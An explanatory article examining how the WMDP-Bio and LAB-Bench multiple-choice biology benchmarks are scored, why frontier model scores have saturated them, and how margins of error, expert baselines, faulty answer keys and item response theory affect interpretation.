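# Why multiple-choice tests of hazardous biology knowledge stopped being informative about AI models

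## What the tests contain and how they are scored

Before releasing a powerful new language model, several large AI developers check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The checks range from experiments with human volunteers to automatically scored quizzes. Two quizzes, both released in 2024, are used often. The biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP-Bio, is a public set of 1,273 four-option questions on topics close to hazardous biology. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions about the ordinary work of biology research.

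When WMDP-Bio was released, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answered about 82% of its questions correctly. Strong models have since scored so close together that the test no longer shows which of them knows more. To interpret a score, readers need to know what the questions cover and how software calculates the percentage from a model's output.

### Why developers wanted a quiz

In 2023 a White House executive order called for an investigation of whether AI could help malicious actors develop biological, chemical and other weapons. AI companies and government institutes were building tests for this and could choose from several methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes controlled studies, red-team exercises and benchmarks. A controlled study compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary resources such as web search. In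 a red-team exercise, people (usually experts) interact with the model to try to draw out harmful information. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually marked automatically, that a developer can easily rerun on the next model.

Controlled studies most directly test whether a model helps people create biological threats, but they are slow and expensive. For OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), researchers recruited and vetted 50 biology experts and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants worked through five tasks in supervised sessions of up to five hours, and specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a ten-point accuracy scale, average scores were higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither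 difference was statistically significant. OpenAI explained that cost, time and the danger of spreading harmful information had limited the study to 100 people, so it could detect only very large effects.

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) objected instead that developers kept existing tests private, ran them by hand and aimed each one at a few specific routes to harm. A low score was therefore weak evidence about other routes, and outside researchers could not build on the work. Li and colleagues also wanted a test to help them develop a method of unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. Researchers tuning such a method have to measure the model again after each change to see whether the knowledge has gone, so they need a public test with automatic scoring. Li and colleagues chose multiple choice because it was already a common format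 for testing what language models know.

FutureHouse, the San Francisco research organization behind LAB-Bench, chose multiple choice mostly for lack of a better option. Software can grade a chosen letter, but grading a written answer takes a human expert or another model. Rodriques (2024), in *LAB-Bench*, explained that for most categories his team did not think the models of the day were reliable enough to do it. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, a paper on the successor test by much the same team, listed multiple choice among the compromises the original had made to simplify grading.

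### The terms, with a question about bread

One question about baking illustrates most of the vocabulary for judging these tests. Which ingredient makes bread dough rise: (A) salt, (B) yeast, (C) olive oil or (D) sugar? The answer is yeast, and the three wrong options are called distractors. Their quality matters because a person who can rule out salt and olive oil has a one-in-two chance of guessing correctly without knowing anything about yeast.

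If a quiz has 100 questions like this one, someone who guesses blindly will get about 25 right. The chance level is therefore 25%, which makes a score of 40% much less impressive than it sounds. If professional bakers average 85% on the same quiz, that figure is the expert baseline. Interpreting it requires knowing conditions such as how long the bakers had, whether they could look things up, and whether pastry chefs had to answer questions about sourdough.

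Quizzes also contain mistakes. If the answer key is plainly wrong on four of the 100 questions, a baker who knows everything about bread will disagree with it four times and score 96%. That score is the ceiling, the highest that perfect knowledge can earn. A quiz is saturated when strong test-takers score close to the ceiling. Three models that score 93%, 94% and 95% may differ a lot in how much they know about bread, but the quiz can measure almost none of that difference. Models can beat the experts before a quiz is saturated. A model at 88% and another at 94% are both ahead of the bakers, and the quiz might still distinguish between them.

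If the real concern is whether someone can bake a loaf, a question about yeast is a proxy question. It covers something easy to test that usually accompanies the skill that is hard to test. Among people the link is fairly good, since those who know the answer have often baked. A language model trained on every cookbook in print could answer correctly but be of limited help to someone whose dough has collapsed. The biological tests also use proxies because a public quiz on the dangerous knowledge itself would spread it.

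### WMDP-Bio

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built WMDP with the data company Scale AI and more than twenty academic institutions, consultants and industry partners. The full set, which also covers cybersecurity and chemistry, cost over $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

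For the biology part, Li and colleagues began with a threat model, an outline of the stages an attacker would have to go through, and wrote questions about knowledge the attacker might need. They sorted biological knowledge into levels of hazard. The least hazardous level is general biology, such as the fact that mitochondria are the powerhouse of the cell, and the most hazardous is information that could directly help someone build a weapon. WMDP-Bio's questions fall between these levels. They cover knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or forms part of the most hazardous information, and the writers left out the most sensitive questions.

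The questions fall into six topics:

- Dual-use virology (228 questions) is about viruses in areas where the same knowledge can serve medicine or harm.
- Bioweapons and bioterrorism draws on the public historical record.
- Reverse genetics and easy editing concerns laboratory techniques for producing and altering viruses from their genetic sequences.
- Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens (233 questions) covers published research into what makes pathogens spread more easily or cause worse disease.
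- Viral vector research (228 questions) deals with viruses as carriers of genes, as in gene therapy.
- Expanding access (135 questions) concerns the barriers that stand between people and hazardous biological materials.

Historical weapons and reverse genetics, the two topics without a figure here, together account for the remaining 449 questions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering hazardous material out of training text, describes the test as a mix of historical, technical and tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is the practical kind that researchers usually pick up in the lab. The paper notes that the test does not directly measure a model's capacity to assist with a biological attack, since that may also depend on skills such as handling images and using tools.

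The test has two published sizes. When the Center for AI Safety announced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, the full set had 4,157 questions, including 1,520 in biology. The current release has 3,668, including 1,273 in biology. The abstract of the revised paper gives the new total but no reason for the change, and the counts don't show whether the 247 missing biology questions were faulty, repetitive or too sensitive. Viral vector research lost 117 questions, nearly half of the biology reduction, while dual-use virology lost only 12. Some charts in the revised paper still use the initial release, so it is worth checking which version an early score is based on.

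The software gives the model a line introducing multiple-choice questions about biology, followed by the question, the four lettered options and the word "Answer:". The prompt is "zero-shot", meaning that it contains no worked examples. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next, and the software compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D. For example, if the model gives 3% to A, 88% to B, 2% to C and 1% to D on the bread question, with the rest spread over other words, the software records B and marks it correct. The final score is the percentage of questions on which the most probable letter matches the key. A model can't decline to answer under this method, because the software records the most probable of the four letters even when a refusal is more likely.

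Another method requires the model to write its choice. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a version of the test for the UK government's evaluation software, uses a prompt that instructs the model to reply with only the word "ANSWER" and a letter, which the software then reads. With this method a model can refuse, and a refusal earns no credit, so a heavily safeguarded model might score lower than its knowledge would suggest. Scores also depend on how a question is presented, which is why Li and colleagues used a standard software package for the open models they tested. They ran GPT-4 by hand with the same template. Two scores on the same 1,273 questions are therefore strictly comparable only if the testers used the same method, and a gap of a point or two between models from different companies could come from the method alone.

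### LAB-Bench

FutureHouse, which wants to automate scientific research, wrote LAB-Bench to track how close language models were to being useful in a biology laboratory. The complete set has 2,457 questions in eight subsets. FutureHouse published about 80% of the questions and held back the rest so that it could later check whether the public ones had leaked into models' training text. The counts below, from Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench*, are for the 1,967 public questions.

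| Subset | What a question requires | Public questions |
|---|---|---|
| LitQA2 | Finding a particular research paper and reasoning over its full text | 199 |
| SuppQA | Finding information in a paper's supplementary material | 82 |
| FigQA | Interpreting a scientific figure, supplied as an image | 181 |
| TableQA | Interpreting a table, supplied as an image | 244 |
| DbQA | Looking up entries in biological databases | 520 |
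| SeqQA | Understanding and manipulating DNA and protein sequences | 600 |
| ProtocolQA | Working out what is wrong with a laboratory protocol | 108 |
| CloningScenarios | Reasoning through a multi-step project to assemble and copy pieces of DNA | 33 |

The subsets differ so much in size that an average over all the questions would not be very informative. DbQA and SeqQA together make up 57% of the public set. CloningScenarios has only 41 questions, 33 of them public, so each public question is worth three percentage points of the subset's score. It is also the hardest subset for people, and FutureHouse expected a trained molecular biologist to need at least ten minutes per question.

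LAB-Bench questions include an extra option, "Insufficient information", which lets a model decline to answer. On a question with three distractors, a blind guess among all five options is right 20% of the time, while a guesser who never declines is right 25% of the time. Because models can decline, there are three figures to report. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right, coverage is the share it attempts, and precision is the share of attempted questions it gets right. A model that attempts 60 questions out of 100 and gets 45 right has 60% coverage, 45% accuracy and 75% precision. A score given as "75% on LAB-Bench" is therefore ambiguous unless the report says which figure it is. A model can raise its precision by skipping hard questions and guessing at easy ones. Rodriques reported that some models scored above chance on CloningScenarios this way, without being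 able to work out the answer to any of the questions.

Scores also depend on which tools the test-taker can use. Many questions in LitQA2, SuppQA, DbQA and SeqQA call for a search engine, a database or DNA-editing software. FutureHouse tested the models without any of these, but let the human participants use whatever tools they had, apart from AI chat tools. Later testers have made other choices. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), which describes a system that retrieves life-sciences literature for AI models, ran four of the subsets both with and without retrieved passages in the prompt. A model's score with a search system attached measures something different from its score alone, even on the same questions.

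### How a research test came to serve as a risk test

AI developers nonetheless use parts of LAB-Bench in their reports on biological risk. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the published evaluations of eight companies. They found that developers used four LAB-Bench subsets (ProtocolQA, SeqQA, CloningScenarios and FigQA), and that LAB-Bench and WMDP were two of the three most common public benchmarks in the reports. Automatically graded question sets of all kinds made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI also wrote a version of ProtocolQA that requires the model to answer in its own words.

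LAB-Bench presumably serves as a proxy for dangerous capability because a model that can help a graduate student fix a failed experiment could do the same for someone with worse intentions. That is plausible, but it makes LAB-Bench a less direct proxy than WMDP-Bio, whose topics were chosen with an attacker in mind. Each ProtocolQA question, for example, presents a laboratory protocol with a planted error and asks what went wrong. Ho and Berg doubt that planted errors resemble the ones people make in the lab, and add that an attacker working from a public protocol could read the correct version.

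## Checking scores against time and human experts

A reader should first compare a score on WMDP-Bio or LAB-Bench with the scores of earlier models and human experts. Suppose a new model answers 88% of WMDP-Bio's questions correctly. That score looks alarming next to an expert baseline of 61%, but ordinary next to the 87% that the AI company xAI reported for one of its models in August 2025.

When WMDP-Bio came out in March 2024, even a small open model scored higher than the expert baseline that researchers later reported. However, people were still well ahead of xAI's models in November 2025 on two of the three LAB-Bench subsets for which the company gives a human score.

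### WMDP-Bio scores since 2024

Li and colleagues reported the first scores in the paper that introduced the test. Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored 65.5%, and Yi-34B, which has 34 billion, scored 76.3%. The researchers hoped to remove knowledge from these two models, and they included GPT-4, which scored 81.6%, as an upper bound on performance.

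Most later scores come from model cards or system cards, in which developers describe a new model's abilities and safety. The Grok scores below are from xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* and *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (both 2025), and its *Grok 4.20 System Card*, *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (all 2026). The four scores from May 2026 are from Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for which Meta tested a new programming model and three open models from 2025.

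| Reported | Model | WMDP-Bio score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Zephyr-7B | 65.5% |
| March 2024 | Yi-34B | 76.3% |
| March 2024 | GPT-4 | 81.6% |
| August 2025 | Grok 4 | 87% (88% for the web version) |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1 | 87% |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 91% |
| May 2026 | Code World Model | 78.1% |
| May 2026 | Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% |
| May 2026 | gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% |
| May 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% |
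| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 90.9% |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 90.0% |

The top score in this table rose by about nine points in the two years after the test came out, and the two later Grok models did not improve on it. Models were also capable of high scores earlier than the table's dates show. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a year before the test came out, and it could already answer four-fifths of the questions.

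Models started much lower on the other two parts of WMDP than on biology. In March 2024 GPT-4 scored 59.7% on the chemistry questions and 51.8% on the cybersecurity questions. Grok 4.6 scored 85.3% and 90.1%, gains of about 26 and 38 points, compared with 8 in biology. The comparison is rough, since the current release has fewer questions in all three parts, but it suggests that the biology part had little room to show progress from the start.

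The scores in the table are not strictly comparable. Li and colleagues used the original 1,520 questions, and their software took the most probable letter as the answer, so the open models had no chance to reason first. Meta let the models write up to 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words) and used another model to extract the final choice when an answer was badly formatted. xAI removed its safeguards to test Grok 4 and Grok 4.1. It described Grok 4.5's 90.9% as a score with safeguards in place, but repeated that figure in the Grok 4.6 card, in a chapter of results obtained without production safeguards unless otherwise stated.

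Differences like these could easily account for the drop from 90.9% to 90.0% between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, which xAI called its most capable model to date. They are much less likely to account for the 24.5-point gap between Zephyr-7B and Grok 4.6. A series of results from a single tester has fewer of these differences. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, publishes a dashboard of its own results on more than a dozen measures, covering more than three years and models from nine companies.

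Comparing models of similar size also helps. Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters, scored 78.1% in 2026. That was lower than GPT-4's score in 2024 and only about two points higher than the score of Yi-34B, a model of nearly the same size. A score of 78% is therefore unremarkable for a mid-sized model built for programming. The same score from a company's largest model would be surprising, and could mean that refusals or formatting problems had lowered it.

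The Grok series may not show the best score any model could reach by August 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did better than Grok 4.6 on most of the coding tests in xAI's Grok 4.6 card, and it might do better on WMDP-Bio too. But a perfect score would be only ten points higher than Grok 4.6's, and mistakes in the answer key would make the possible lead even smaller.

### What the human score of 61% means

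xAI's model cards for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 list a human baseline of 61%, taken from outside the company, beside the WMDP-Bio scores. Among the sources for its baselines, xAI cites *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models*, a 2025 report by Dev and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Ho and Berg took their human baseline for WMDP-Bio from the same report.

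xAI gives only the percentage. Its cards leave out how many experts took the test, what they specialised in, how long they had and whether they could search the web. Any of these could change the result. Web access would presumably raise it, since many of the questions draw on published research. Time matters too, because at one minute per question the full test would take a person more than 21 hours. A study is therefore likely to give each expert only a sample, and a baseline from a few people answering small samples could be off by several points. A model that scored 65% might not really be ahead of the experts. For a model at 90%, an error of that size would make no difference to the comparison.

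WMDP-Bio covers much more than most careers in biology do, which helps explain the expert baseline of 61%. Its six topics range from the history of weapons programmes to the design of viral vectors, and a researcher who builds vectors for gene therapy has no professional reason to know the history. A virologist who got 95% of the 228 dual-use virology questions right and 54% of the other 1,045 would score 61% overall. Guessing also raises scores, since someone who knows 48% of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest will, on average, score 61%.

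Suppose the test has one such specialist for each of its six topics, all with the same pattern of strengths. Each scores roughly 60% alone, but the group scores 95% if each specialist answers only the questions on their own topic. A model that scores 90% is far ahead of every individual but behind the group, and it may score lower than the virologist on virology. "Above expert" on WMDP-Bio therefore means that a model scores higher than a typical specialist on all the topics combined. This is a fairly natural result for a system trained on text from every field.

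xAI became more careful about this over time. In August 2025 xAI wrote that Grok 4's biology capabilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines", with human scores from two other biology tests as support. By November xAI was warning that existing baselines probably underestimate experts with experience in a question's particular area. It repeated the warning in April 2026.

A better-designed baseline gives experts questions from their own field, as SecureBio did with biologists for its Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a score of 33% on that test is enough to beat the median expert, and the Beam model got 48.5% on the test's 200 text-only questions. Breadth can't explain the low human score, because the experts were answering questions in their own specialities, so beating them is more impressive than beating a virologist on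 a quiz about six subjects.

The 61% expert baseline for WMDP-Bio mainly shows that models passed it early. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, was already above it in 2024 with 65.5%, and so is every other score in the table. Calling a model "above expert" on this test therefore doesn't distinguish Zephyr-7B from a model released in 2026.

### LAB-Bench, one subset at a time

FutureHouse collected the human scores for LAB-Bench for the original 2024 paper. Participants could use tools, so their scores are a demanding baseline for a model without tools. xAI reports accuracy, so declining to answer doesn't raise its models' scores.

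| Subset | Human baseline | Grok 4 (2025) | Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | Grok 4.20 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 79% | 76% | 79% | 79% |
| CloningScenarios | 60% | 45% | 46% | 67% |
| FigQA | 77% | 29% | 34% | 66% |

xAI's models reached human level on ProtocolQA in November 2025 and were still at that level five months later. At 79%, they got about a fifth of the questions wrong. Those questions might be too hard for them, or some of the answer keys might be faulty, and we can't tell which from the average score.

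Models took longer to overtake people on CloningScenarios. Grok 4.1 was 14 points behind in November 2025, and Grok 4.20 was seven points ahead in April 2026. That lead is uncertain, because seven points is only about two questions on the public set of 33. Tools may also have contributed, since xAI evaluated Grok 4.20 in settings where it had access to the company's internal tools, and the Grok 4.1 card contains no similar statement.

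This change appears only in the table of the Grok 4.20 card. In the accompanying text, xAI wrote that the model performs worse than human baselines on FigQA and CloningScenarios, which contradicts the company's own figures for CloningScenarios. The sentence is almost identical to one in the Grok 4.1 card, where it was correct, so xAI probably carried it over without updating it.

FigQA scores mostly reflect vision, because every question depends on an image. Grok 4 scored 29%, not far above chance. Grok 4.20 scored 37 points higher, which xAI attributed to training on images as well as text. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the model learned much more biology. Grok 4.20 still scored 11 points below people.

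These results cover only one developer's models, so they may not show when an AI model first outscored people on each test. Another company's model may have done so on CloningScenarios before April 2026, or may already have done so on FigQA. A full history would need the best score from any developer at each date.

More recent Grok model cards are harder to use because xAI has combined the questions on protocols, sequences and cloning into a single score. Grok 4.5 scored 71.1% and Grok 4.6 scored 80.7%. xAI does not explain how it weighted the three subsets. If it pooled the public questions and weighted each one equally, SeqQA's 600 would make up 81% of the total and CloningScenarios' 33 only about 4%. A model could then get every cloning question wrong and still score 95%. Neither combined score can be compared with the human baselines, which are for the separate subsets.

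The Grok 4.6 card also lists scores on an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, 87.0% for Grok 4.5 and 79.6% for Grok 4.6, so the newer model did worse here even though it improved on the multiple-choice questions. Neither score should be compared with the human score of 79%, because the people tested could choose from written answers.

### Whether both tests were saturated by 2024

In June 2025, Ho and Berg charted model scores over time against human baselines on 11 biology and chemistry benchmarks, including WMDP-Bio and five LAB-Bench subsets. They concluded that models mostly scored below experts in early 2023 but had since clearly passed them on most of the tests. They described WMDP and LAB-Bench as "largely saturated", but not SecureBio's virology test. The scores came from several developers and research groups that tested models under different conditions, so the chart is more reliable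 for showing change over two years than for comparing two particular models.

The looser claim that both tests stopped being informative in 2024 is about right for WMDP-Bio. All three models in the original paper scored above the later expert baseline, and the strongest left little room for improvement. The test was still useful for weaker models, though. Zephyr-7B and GPT-4 scored 16 points apart in 2024, and Code World Model and Llama 4 Maverick still scored eight points apart in 2026. A developer could reasonably use the test to check whether a small model had lost biological knowledge, even though it no longer helped much in ranking the largest models.

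LAB-Bench was not yet saturated in 2024. xAI's models had matched people on ProtocolQA by November 2025, but they still got 21% of the answers wrong, and whether the subset is saturated depends on how many of its questions have a sound answer. CloningScenarios was too hard for the models of 2024, and Grok 4.20's score of 67% leaves plenty of room for improvement. FigQA was the furthest from saturated, at least for xAI, whose models scored close to chance on it in 2025. The combined score for protocols, sequences and cloning was also still rising in 2026, by almost ten points between two models that were about a point apart on WMDP-Bio.

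Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of tests. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, they found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but that a harder group still separates models. Recent gains were concentrated among these harder tasks. A benchmark's average score can hide such gains if every strong model already answers most of its questions correctly.

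Ho and Berg leave three LAB-Bench subsets (DbQA, TableQA and SuppQA) out of their chart, and they found none of the three in developers' risk reports. Together these subsets contain 846 of the 1,967 public questions, or 43%. Anyone who describes all of LAB-Bench as saturated is therefore relying on results from little more than half of it.

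## Measuring whether the test can still tell models apart

Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 scored 90.9% and 90.0% on WMDP-Bio, a difference of about 11 questions out of 1,273. With a slightly different set of questions, the newer model might have come out ahead. A test's length and two models' scores are enough to calculate how large a gap has to be before chance is an unlikely explanation. It takes more data to find out how many answers in the key are wrong and which questions strong models still miss.

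### The margin of error on a score

WMDP-Bio's questions are a sample of all the questions that experts could have written on the same topics. Another 1,273 questions, just as hard on average, would have given every model a slightly different score, much as a second opinion poll gives slightly different results from the first. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, then

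standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

In its report on Code World Model, Meta gave a score of 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. With 1,273 questions, the standard error of that score is √(0.863 × 0.137 / 1,273) ≈ 0.0096, or just under one percentage point. Testers usually quote a margin of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, which contains the model's true level about 95% of the time. For gpt-oss-120b, that margin is 1.9 points. Meta reported the same margin, which it calculated by repeatedly resampling its results and measuring how much the average varied.

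Luck affects both models' scores, so the margin of error on the gap between them is wider than the margin on either score. The gap's margin is 1.96 times the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. The first three gaps below come from Meta's report and the last from xAI's model cards.

| Models compared | Gap in points | Margin on the gap | Can the test tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
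| Llama 4 Maverick (86.4%) and gpt-oss-120b (86.3%) | 0.1 | 2.7 | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick (86.4%) and Qwen3-Coder (83.2%) | 3.2 | 2.8 | Just |
| Llama 4 Maverick (86.4%) and Code World Model (78.1%) | 8.3 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 (90.9%) and Grok 4.6 (90.0%) | 0.9 | 2.3 | No |

The scores of Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b differ by about one question, which is too little to determine which model knows more. The error bars for Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick overlap slightly, but the gap between their scores is still larger than chance would usually produce, so it is a mistake to look only at whether error bars overlap.

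Meta pointed out that its margins combine uncertainty from the limited number of questions with uncertainty from the model, which may answer the same question differently on a second try. Repeated runs reduce only the second kind. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models ten times on each of eight biology tests, which gives a steadier average for each model but doesn't add any questions. Meta's margins also don't account for differences in prompts or safeguards between developers, so they are a minimum when comparing scores from different companies.

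LAB-Bench's subsets are much shorter than WMDP-Bio, so their margins of error are much wider. At a score of 79% on ProtocolQA's 108 public questions, the margin is 7.7 points. (Meta counted 82 questions in the subset, which would make the margin 8.8 points.) Grok 4 scored 76% on ProtocolQA and Grok 4.1 scored 79%, a difference of about three questions, which is too small to show progress.

xAI's models scored 46% on CloningScenarios in November 2025 and 67% in April 2026. If xAI used the 33 public questions, the margin of error on that 21-point gain is 23 points, although the formula is only approximate for so few questions. In that case, the two scores alone aren't enough to rule out luck.

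### Comparing models question by question

Comparing total scores ignores the useful fact that both models answered the same questions. Suppose model A gets 1,146 of WMDP-Bio's 1,273 questions right (90.0%) and model B gets 1,120 (88.0%). Based on totals alone, the 2.0-point gap is within the 2.4-point margin of error.

Now suppose we can also see which questions each model got right. Both were right on 1,083 questions and both were wrong on 90, so those questions don't help us tell which model is better. On the remaining 100, A alone was right 63 times and B alone was right 37 times. If the models were equally good, each of these 100 questions would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 63 to 37 would occur only about 1% of the time. So A is probably better, even though we couldn't tell from the totals.

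The standard error of the gap is now roughly the square root of the number of disagreements, divided by the number of questions, which is √100 / 1,273, or 0.8 points. That makes the margin 1.5 points instead of 2.4. The formula for totals gives a wider margin because it treats A and B as if they had answered different sets of questions, one of which might have been easier. When both answer the same questions, the margin doesn't need to allow for that difference.

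The same method might settle the question about CloningScenarios. A rise from 46% to 67% on 33 questions means about seven more correct answers. If Grok 4.20 correctly answered every question that Grok 4.1 did, plus seven more, equally good models would produce such a one-sided result less than 2% of the time. If it instead gained ten questions and lost three, the chance is about 9%, which is much less convincing. xAI could check which happened from its own records, but it publishes only percentages in its model cards.

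The gain in precision depends on how often the two models disagree, and models with similar total scores can disagree often. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested language models on more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. They found 41 pairs of models that a 40-question test could not tell apart. A typical pair still differed on about 1,050 questions in the full set, so models that tie on the total may know different things.

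Outsiders can cheaply collect results for each question if a model is publicly available. For *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) ran 29 models on WMDP-Bio and on another test nine times as long. This took one day and cost about $100.

### How faulty answer keys lower the ceiling

The arithmetic so far has assumed that every answer key is right, but some keys are not. Suppose a question asks which part of an animal cell contains DNA: (A) the nucleus, (B) a mitochondrion, (C) a ribosome or (D) the cell membrane. If the key is A, B is also correct, because mitochondria contain a little DNA. A test-taker who knows this has to guess which answer the writer intended, while one who has forgotten it will choose A and get the mark.

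WMDP-Bio contains at least one question whose answer key may be wrong. It asks how to tell a natural epidemic from a deliberate attack. One option is "Both A and C", but the key accepts only A. If C is also true, the best-informed test-takers will choose the combined option and be marked wrong.

The expert checks before release should have caught most of the obvious mistakes, but there doesn't seem to be a published audit that estimates how many faulty questions remain. Audits of other tests are the best available guide.

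*Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a paper on how well models know UK government health guidance, has the most useful of these audits because its reviewers checked a random sample of 800 questions, about a tenth of the test. They estimated that 5.5% of all the questions were ambiguous or invalid, with a margin of error from 4.1% to 7.3%. In most of the bad questions, another option was as good as the one marked correct. A perfectly informed model would still get about half of those right by guessing between the two, so the researchers put the highest attainable score at about 97%, rather than 94.5%.

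Other audits start with the questions most likely to be wrong. *BioEVAL* (2026) tested 21 models on its 380 multiple-choice questions about bioengineering. Its developers then reviewed selected questions with extreme results, including those that almost every model missed. They withheld 21 of the 380, two for removal and 19 for revision. That is also 5.5%, but this figure is closer to a minimum because the reviewers did not look at most of the questions.

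*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical question answering, used an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the auditor. It reviewed 612 questions without seeing how any of the twelve tested models had answered, and 125 of its objections were upheld on a second review. Some of the most suspicious questions were the 94 that all twelve models had missed and on which at least eight had chosen the same "wrong" option. The objection was upheld for 59 of these. In 45 cases the auditor's own answer was the one most of the models had chosen. The key could be wrong, or the auditor and the models could share a mistake, so the researchers released the flagged questions for clinicians to review.

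If WMDP-Bio's answer key is wrong on 5% of questions, a perfectly informed model scores 95%. A model that scores 90% has then correctly answered 90/95, or 94.7%, of the sound questions, assuming it never picks a wrong answer that matches a wrong key. If the faulty questions instead have two equally good answers, the model gets half of them right by luck, which raises the highest achievable score and makes the correction smaller. The table shows both cases.

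| Faulty questions | Type of fault | Ceiling | What a score of 90% means on the sound questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 90.0% |
| 5% | Wrong key | 95% | 94.7% |
| 5% | Two equally good answers | 97.5% | 92.1% |
| 10% | Wrong key | 90% | 100% |
| 10% | Two equally good answers | 95% | 94.4% |

A score of 90% could therefore come from a model that misses one sound question in ten or from one that misses none. Grok 4.20 scored 91%, so at most 9% of the keys disagree with its answers. If a tenth of the keys were wrong, it could have reached 91% only by matching some of the wrong ones, either by mistake or because it had seen the answers in training. About 10% is therefore the highest plausible rate of wrong keys, and a rate near the 5.5% in the health test seems more likely.

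With a ceiling of 95% on WMDP-Bio, a model scoring 90% can gain only five more points. It is fair to call the test saturated, because two scores in that range have to differ by about two points for the difference to be meaningful, which leaves room for perhaps two more distinguishable steps.

ProtocolQA may still be able to measure progress that WMDP-Bio can't. Grok 4.20 scored 79% on this subset, which would be the ceiling only if about a fifth of the answer keys were wrong, several times the rate in the health test. Bad questions may explain some of the model's 23 or so misses, but probably not all of them.

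### Whether bad keys change the ranking

Faulty answer keys lower every model's score, but they may not change the ranking. In the medical study, removing the 125 flagged questions raised all twelve models' scores by two or three points and changed their order only by separating two models that had been tied.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with the opposite result. Earlier reviewers had judged 88 of the 997 questions to be invalid in the version studied of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Correcting for these moved DeepSeek-R1 from third from the bottom to second place. Such shifts are most likely when strong models get nearly all the sound questions right, because then most of their lost marks come from faulty questions, and the ranking depends on which models' answers happen to match the mistakes.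 The same may be true of the top models on WMDP-Bio.

Truong and colleagues also developed a way to find faulty questions from the pattern of models' answers. If a total score sums up a model's ability, stronger models should do better than weaker ones on every question. The method therefore flags questions on which stronger models do worse, so that an expert can review them. On nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions had clear faults. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applied a related method to results from 114 models. Of the questions flagged, 81% had a wrong label or depended on opinion, compared with 3% of the rest.

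These methods are good for deciding which questions to check first, but they can't show that the rest are sound. If a question has a wrong answer key and every model misses it, there is no pattern to detect. A rule about stronger models also proves nothing if the test mixes several skills, since a model could be stronger overall but weaker in one of them. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), which looks for questions whose answers change when the researchers add noise, reports that its flagged questions were faulty more often than randomly selected ones, but that it missed most of the faults experts had found. Somebody would still have to read a random sample of questions to get an error rate for WMDP-Bio.

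### Item response theory

Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b tied on WMDP-Bio's 1,273 questions, but not on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology experiments. On the 101 questions without images, the only ones Meta used, gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7% and Llama 4 Maverick 27.3%, a gap of 13 points with a margin of error of about 11. The virology test may require skills that WMDP-Bio doesn't, but the result shows that a short test can separate models when a longer one can't, if its questions are hard enough.

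Item response theory makes this precise. Psychologists developed it for human exams, and it underlies admission tests such as the GRE. It uses the answers of many test-takers to estimate how able each one is and, at the same time, how each question behaves. A common version gives the probability that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly as

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, a is its discrimination and c is the chance of guessing correctly, about 0.25 with four options. The usual scale for θ puts the average test-taker at 0 and a strong one at 2.

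On a question with a difficulty of 1, a discrimination of 2 and a guessing term of 0.25, an average model (θ = 0) is right 34% of the time, a model whose ability matches the question's difficulty (θ = 1) 63%, and a strong model (θ = 2) 91%. An answer to this question is therefore good evidence of which kind of model gave it. If the discrimination is 0.5 instead, the average model is right 53% of the time and the strong one 72%, so the same answer is much weaker evidence.

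If the question is instead very easy, with a difficulty of −4 and the original discrimination of 2, all three models get it right more than 99.9% of the time. The question adds one mark to every total, so removing it would not change the differences between the models' scores. A question that every model misses is just as useless for comparing them.

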